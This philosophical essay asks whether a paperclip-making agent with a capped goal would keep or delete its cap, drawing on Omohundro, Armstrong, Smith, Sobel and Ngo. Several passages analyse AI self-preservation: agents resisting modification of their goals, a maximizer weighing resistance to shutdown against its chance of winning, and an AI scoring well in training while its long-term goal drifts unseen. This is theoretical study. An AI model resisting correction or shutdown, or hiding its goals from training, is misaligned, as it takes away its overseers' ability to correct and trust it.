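The agent could judge by the goal it already has. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. Like Gandhi with the pill, it would resist being made to want to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess, whether or not it thinks chess is the better game.

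The same reasoning applies when the agent decides now whether its future self will have a cap, judging the results by its present goal. The table covers two situations. In the first, the future self faces the earlier choice between 10,000 paperclips for certain and a 1% chance of two million. In the second, it has enough wire for 50,000 paperclips and runs no risk.

| Situation | Present goal | Value of a future self with the cap | Value of a future self without it |
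|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | min(X, 10,000) | 10,000 | 100 |
| Gamble | X | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Spare wire | min(X, 10,000) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Spare wire | X | 10,000 | 50,000 |

A future self without a cap would take the gamble. To the capped agent, a 1% chance of two million is worth only 1% of 10,000, or 100 units, so it would lose 9,900 units by deleting its cap in the first situation and gain nothing in the second. A maximizer that adopted a cap would lose 10,000 units in the first and 40,000 in the second.

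Neither the maximizer nor the capped agent can gain by changing its goal unless somebody else reacts to the change. A future self with the goal u chooses the option with the highest expected u, and no other choice can be better by the standard of u. This is true of any u, so an agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible would keep its goal too, as one would expect from the parity argument. The maximizer's approval of its own goal isn't evidence that the goal is less arbitrary, because the capped agent approves of its goal for the same reason.

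But the table isn't quite symmetrical, because the maximizer loses in both situations and the capped agent loses only in the gamble. Outside the gamble, a future self without a cap will still make ten thousand paperclips, and the capped agent doesn't mind a surplus. It worries that its future self would stake the first ten thousand on a chance of millions. An agent that wanted exactly ten thousand would object to the surplus as well.

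These results depend on the agent judging the future by its present goal. If it judged each possible future by the goal it would have in that future, it would switch to a goal that gave every outcome an enormous score, whether or not its original goal was capped. The way designers state the goal can create a related danger. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines a chess robot that wants the number in its win counter to be as high as possible. It can change the number without playing chess. A capped paperclip agent with the same defect would set its counter to 10,000 and stop.

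### Changes that pay

An agent that judges by its present goal may still have reasons to change that goal. Omohundro thinks a system would accept a new goal if refusing would be worse by the standard of its present goal. For example, a defeated military system would accept a modification that preserved some of its original goals to avoid being destroyed, and a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

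A maximizer could accept a cap to avoid being shut down. Suppose its developers can read its goal and will shut down any machine without a cap. If it accepts the cap, it can make 10,000 paperclips. If it resists and wins, it can make a million, and if it resists and loses, it makes none. Under its current goal, u = X, it should accept the cap if its chance of winning is below 1%. It would also bargain for a higher cap, since that would let it make more paperclips. A capped agent could similarly agree to give up its cap in a bargain with someone who wanted more paperclips. In both cases the agent changes its goal because of what other people will do, and it would have the same reason even if the size of the cap were perfectly justified.

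Another possible reason to delete the cap is Bostrom's exception for parts of a goal that take too many resources to store. Suppose storing the cap takes 20 bits of memory, worth a billionth of a paperclip to the agent. If the only danger in deleting the cap is the gamble in the table, where the agent would lose 9,900 units, it should keep the cap unless the chance of meeting that gamble is below about one in ten trillion. If it never faces any risk, it can delete the cap and lose nothing. Omohundro doubts that such cases will come up often.

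The exception most relevant to the dispute about arbitrariness is what Bostrom calls a preference concerning one's own goal content. His example is an agent that wants to become an agent motivated by compassion. A paperclip agent might want to make ten thousand paperclips and also want its goal to contain no arbitrary numbers. If the second desire were strong enough, the agent would delete the cap and keep making paperclips. But that desire would have to come from its designers or its training, and another agent might equally well have a fondness for round numbers. The desire to be free of arbitrary numbers would be another terminal desire, and the agent couldn't justify it either.

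### The satisficer's exception

A satisficer, which settles for any option with high enough expected utility, has less reason to resist becoming a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that it would lose nothing by the change. Measured by the utility function U that the satisficer already has,

E[U, if the agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if the agent satisfices U].

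A maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows for an exception if others punish the agent for being a maximizer. He adds that becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way for a satisficer to reach its target if its own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is easy.

A satisficer has less reason to become a maximizer if it would merely lose nothing than if it would gain something, and one reader asked why a satisficer that already expected to reach its target would bother to change. Another reader described a case in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. Sally is a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, he gives her ten. She knows that she would accept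 the nine, so she expects 8.5 on average, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect an average of nine, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

Sally could avoid the need to rewrite herself by deciding on a whole strategy beforehand and sticking to it. Armstrong accepts this, but points out that she would then already be acting like a maximizer.

Sally's case changes if the limit is in her utility function, so that she maximizes the expected value of min(X, 9). The prize of ten is now worth nine to her, so she expects 8.5 units whether she plans to accept the first offer or refuse it. She would gain nothing by becoming an ordinary maximizer of X.

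In Armstrong's argument, the agent's decision rule changes but its utility function stays the same. A satisficer with u = X turns into a maximizer of X because its utility function was already X. A satisficer with u = min(X, 10,000) would turn into a maximizer of min(X, 10,000), which is the capped agent. When a commenter suggested putting the limit inside the utility function, Armstrong replied that this was just a utility maximizer with a bounded utility function. So his argument doesn't lead from a capped goal to an uncapped one.

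A capped agent might still build a maximizer. Another commenter thinks the real problem with satisficers is that building a machine that gathers resources without limit is often a quick and effective way to reach a target, and the machine may keep running after the target is met. The capped agent has no reason to switch it off, since the surplus does no harm by its standards. It would only want to be sure that the machine didn't risk the first ten thousand paperclips. An observer who saw a planet covered in paperclips might wrongly conclude that the agent had given up its cap.

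### Revising for unity

An agent that judges everything by its present goal treats that goal as beyond criticism. Many people are willing to question their own desires. When they notice that two conflict, or that one doesn't fit with the rest, they try to work out something more coherent. An agent that did the same might have a reason to drop its cap, one that the argument from goal preservation leaves out.

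The philosopher Michael Smith described this process in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. A person starts with many separate desires and asks whether adding a more general one would explain and justify them. If it would, the new set is more unified, and Smith thinks that makes it rationally preferable, much as a theory that unifies scattered observations is preferable to a list of them.

This does not carry over directly to the paperclip agent, which wants a first paperclip, a second, and so on up to ten thousand. A general desire for paperclips would explain all of these desires, but it would also add an endless supply of new ones. A desire to have ten thousand paperclips would explain the same desires, as well as why the agent doesn't want a 10,001st.

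The agent has one desire, not ten thousand, so that desire has nothing to conflict with. Unity becomes relevant if the agent wants more than one thing. Suppose it wants 10,000 paperclips, 10,000 staples and 10,000 drawing pins. The desire that unifies these is for 10,000 of every kind of fastener, so a search for unity would make the cap more general. If the caps were 9,000, 10,000 and 12,500 instead, "as many fasteners as possible" would look more attractive as a unifying desire, although "about ten thousand of each" would stay closer to the agent's original desires.

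An agent doesn't have to adopt a set of desires just because it is more unified than another, since many other sets might be equally unified. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, denies that rational deliberation has to include making one's desires systematic at all.

Smith doesn't think that unity removes arbitrariness. As Smith (2024) explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, people can want very different things without any failure of generality, coherence or unity. In the 1994 book he therefore added a further condition, that a desire is non-arbitrary only if every possible being whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would share it. He says that even if all actual people wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would still be arbitrary, because in some other possible world everyone might have wanted something else. The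 goal in this example is uncapped, like the maximizer's, and pleasure has far more to recommend it than paperclips.

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) doubts that Smith can expect this much agreement. Smith's ideal deliberators have no false beliefs, know everything relevant, reason well, and want their desires to be coherent. None of these conditions specifies what they should want. The two paperclip agents could meet them all, since neither is mistaken about wire, and neither would find its own goal inconsistent merely because the other pointed out that their goals differ.

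Sobel also rejects the idea that a desire gives someone a reason to act only if every rational being would share it. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and he thinks this preference gives him a reason to choose chocolate even though he could rationally have preferred vanilla. If Smith were right that there are no reasons without agreement, a person who discovered that other rational agents disagreed with her would have no reason even to avoid pain. On Sobel's view, the agent can have a reason to aim for ten thousand even if that number is arbitrary.

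Sobel borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals, which helps explain what the agent is asking. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, so he treats his dislike as a taste. He opposes cruelty even for a version of himself who wanted to be cruel, which makes his opposition an ideal. An agent that judges every change by min(X, 10,000) treats its cap as an ideal. If it treated the cap as a taste, it would be content for its future self to pursue whatever number that self wanted. It could then give up the cap without regret, but it would have no reason to, just as Gibbard has no reason to acquire a liking for spinach.

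Smith now considers his 1994 argument for convergence a failure. To explain why, he invents two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, one of whom is a utilitarian and the other not. Each examines the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a coherent set of desires. Smith can't say which of them reasoned from credible premises without first assuming which desires are right. He has since argued that any ideal agent must want everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere with anyone's doing so. If he is right, both paperclip agents have a serious fault. But correcting it would require adding two desires, which would make their goals more complicated and leave open whether to keep the cap.

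### Ngo's argument that goals become simpler

Richard Ngo's argument about simple goals is a prediction about what intelligent agents will come to want. He offers it as a reconstruction of Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking, without endorsing it or claiming that Yudkowsky would. The version he wrote after Garrabrant's objection has three premises.

1. As agents become more intelligent, they compress their representations of the world.
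2. The simplest goals are broad in scope, and an agent can evaluate them by adding up the values of separate parts.
3. As agents become more intelligent, their goals will therefore move towards goals of that kind.

The first premise is about finding patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. A scientific law similarly summarizes many observations. Ngo doesn't say how an AI would find such patterns, only that it would have to find them to be intelligent.

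The second premise does count against the cap. Suppose two workshops hold 6,000 paperclips each. An agent with u = X can evaluate each workshop separately and add the results to get 12,000. An agent with a cap of 10,000 would get the wrong answer that way, since the two workshops together are worth only 10,000 to it. It has to know what is in one workshop before it can work out how much the other adds. Ngo argues that an additive goal lets the agent ignore such interactions.

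Ngo's third premise relies on a process he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness may decide that these matter because they usually increase welfare. She will behave much as before in everyday situations, but very differently in a philosopher's thought experiment.

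Utilitarians also disagree about how far to simplify. Some think welfare consists of a list of good things, which preserves more of what people ordinarily value but takes a long time to specify. Others think welfare is getting what one prefers, which is quicker to specify but gives weight to preferences that seem pointless. Hedonists count only pleasure, and extreme hedonists would be happy to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most of it. Ngo compares this to an AI that fills the universe with copies of some tiny pattern.

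Ngo doubts that training would prevent such a change, because an AI that understood its training could score well whatever its long-term goal was, a possibility Carlsmith also discusses. A general pressure towards simple representations could then change the goal without any visible effect.

The paperclip agent knows that its goal is min(X, 10,000) and that extra wire makes no difference to that goal. "Get as many as possible" agrees with the goal up to ten thousand paperclips and contradicts it after that. If the agent systematized its values, it might still come to see "get ten thousand" as a special case of "get as many as possible" that applied when it had wire for only ten thousand. That reading would be natural if its designers had picked the number because of the wire.

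### Ngo's doubts

Ngo's first objection to his own argument is that intelligence also requires speed. In principle one could derive all of chemistry from fundamental physics, but a chemist who had to do this every time would get nothing done. He gives the example of a park ranger who knows thousands of facts about the animals in her park and then learns about evolution. The theory explains many of the facts, but she doesn't forget them, because she needs to recall them quickly. Her knowledge becomes better organized and takes up slightly more space.

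Ngo therefore replaces compression with "systematicity", which is roughly how far an agent could rederive its detailed representations from a few general ones. This makes his argument more plausible as a claim about minds but weakens the case against the cap, because an agent's system of thought can be orderly and still include the number ten thousand as a detail, just as the ranger's can include the number of owls in the park.

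A second objection is that an agent might compress its beliefs and leave its goals alone, since only beliefs have to fit the world. Ngo replies that beliefs and goals aren't clearly distinct, because having a goal is a lot like believing that achieving it would be good. He also thinks an agent benefits from systematizing its goals. It needs a way to settle conflicts between them, and if it pursues them hard, it will keep running into borderline cases. Deciding each case arbitrarily would make its concepts more and more complicated, so it will look for a principle.

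This reply seems right for an agent with many goals. The capped agent has only one, and borderline paperclips matter less to it than to the maximizer. By Ngo's reasoning, the maximizer is under more pressure to revise its idea of a paperclip than the capped agent is to revise its number.

The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that AIs would have a reason to stop their goals from changing and would try to do so. He suggests that they would even accept being less intelligent to preserve their goals. Unlike human developers' efforts to control the process, this reason doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable. Ngo proposes a theory of ideal agents in which conserving existing goals is as basic as simplicity. He calls this an intuition and hasn't worked it out in detail, but such an agent could keep a capped goal.

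### Whether a shorter description is a different goal

Another objection, from a commenter on Ngo's posts, is that Ngo uses "simpler" in two senses. Suppose a dim AI has the goal of choosing 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the first ten numbers. If it later becomes cleverer and learns the concept of an even number, it can describe its goal more briefly as "choose an even number". The same five numbers still satisfy the goal, so it hasn't changed. On this view, a more intelligent agent has better concepts, which let it describe nearly everything more briefly, including whatever it already wanted.

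Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more things than a single-celled paramecium does, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. He represents many more topics than other people do, though he may represent each one more compactly.

Ngo replied that some goals can't survive a change of concepts. Someone who believes the earth is flat may want to reach its edge. If she learns it is round, she can keep the goal only by maintaining an elaborate picture of a world with different physics and faked photographs from space. She is more likely to reinterpret it as going into space, reaching the poles, or exploring new places. Goals that are merely untidy face a weaker form of the same pressure. An agent that cared about "air" would discover that air is a mixture, about 78% nitrogen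 and 21% oxygen, and would have to decide whether slightly different mixtures still counted. It might find it easier to care about gases in general.

The two didn't reach agreement. The commenter accepted that some things the agent used to distinguish might look the same under its new concepts, but still expected the goal to change only slightly. Ngo expected larger changes.

The commenter has the stronger argument about the cap. An agent that started writing ten thousand as 10^4 would have a shorter description of its goal, but it would still stop caring at the same paperclip. Deleting the number would change what it did with the next piece of wire. Ten thousand is also not much like the edge of the earth, because no discovery in physics is likely to make the number incoherent or untidy. "Paperclip" is far more vulnerable, since the agent might learn that the boundary between a paperclip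 and a bent wire matters no more than the one between air and other gases. Ngo's examples therefore suggest that a change of concepts would give the agents more reason to revise X, which they both have, than to revise the cap.

### Where simplification stops

Suppose the agent nevertheless decides that a simpler goal is better, and that this outweighs its wish to keep its current goal. As with training, a preference for simplicity strong enough to remove the cap might also remove paperclips from the goal. If the definition of a paperclip takes 5,000 bits and the cap another 20, deleting the cap shortens the goal by 0.4%. The agent could shorten it far more by wanting hydrogen instead of paperclips, or almost entirely by wanting nothing.

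Ngo's argument has the same implication, as he acknowledges. The agents at the end of his process want some small pattern that is easy to specify, and it would be a coincidence if that pattern were a paperclip. So the maximizer can't use the argument to show that a reflecting agent would end up with the maximizer's own goal. The hedonist in his example gives up honesty and dignity to make her view simpler, but she doesn't give up pleasure, though that would make it simpler still. She keeps pleasure because she thinks it is good, and the paperclip agent has no such belief about paperclips.

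The agent needs a rule that removes the number that caps its goal and keeps the rest of the goal. It might try removing only free parameters, but the minimum length of wire in a paperclip is a free parameter too. Without that minimum, any speck of bent wire would count as a paperclip, and the agent would be much closer to a goal of making tiny patterns.

A more promising rule is to keep every definite preference between outcomes that are certain, and to turn indifference into preference wherever that makes the goal simpler. The capped agent prefers 9,000 paperclips to 8,000 and is indifferent between 10,000 and 20,000. The goal u = X keeps the first preference and replaces the indifference with a preference for 20,000. Wanting hydrogen instead would break the rule because the agent would sometimes have to prefer fewer paperclips. Wanting nothing would also break it because the agent would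 no longer prefer 9,000 paperclips to 8,000. The rule therefore favors u = X over both alternatives, which the maximizer hoped simplicity alone would do.

The rule has some awkward features, though. An agent that wants exactly ten thousand prefers it to every other number, so the agent would have to keep that number. In the workshop whose workers speak of "quota" and "surplus", the capped goal is already the shorter one, so the rule wouldn't remove the cap. And u = log(X + 1) ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as u = X, so the agent would need another reason to choose between the two functions.

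The rule also treats the agent's indifference to the 10,001st paperclip as a gap in its preferences to be filled, but that indifference is what makes the goal capped. Suppose the agent gives each surplus paperclip a value of a millionth of a unit. Then 20,000 paperclips are worth 10,000.01 units, and the agent will accept a one-in-ten-million risk of losing everything to get from 10,000 to 20,000. The capped agent definitely prefers to refuse that bet. Giving the surplus a smaller value would reduce the acceptable risk but not eliminate it. If the agent has to preserve its definite preferences between gambles as well as between certain outcomes, it can't give the surplus any value, and the cap stays.

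The agent could instead weigh simplicity against what it would lose, judged by its present goal, if it made a change. This is close to what Ngo suggests when he gives the two equal standing. The agent would have to decide how many paperclips each bit saved is worth. Suppose it decides on one. Deleting the cap saves 20 bits, which is then worth 20 paperclips, so it will delete the cap if the chance of facing the gamble in the table, which would lose it 9,900 paperclips, is below about 1 in 500. Giving up paperclips altogether would save about 5,000 bits, but the agent would forgo the 10,000 paperclips it expects to make, so it will keep wanting them. At three paperclips a bit, it would give them up. At a hundredth of a paperclip a bit, it would keep the cap unless the chance of the gamble was below about 1 in 50,000.

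At some rates, then, a reflecting agent would delete the number and keep everything else. But the agent has to pick one of those rates, and if it could give no reason for ten thousand, it is hard to see what reason it could give for one paperclip per bit.
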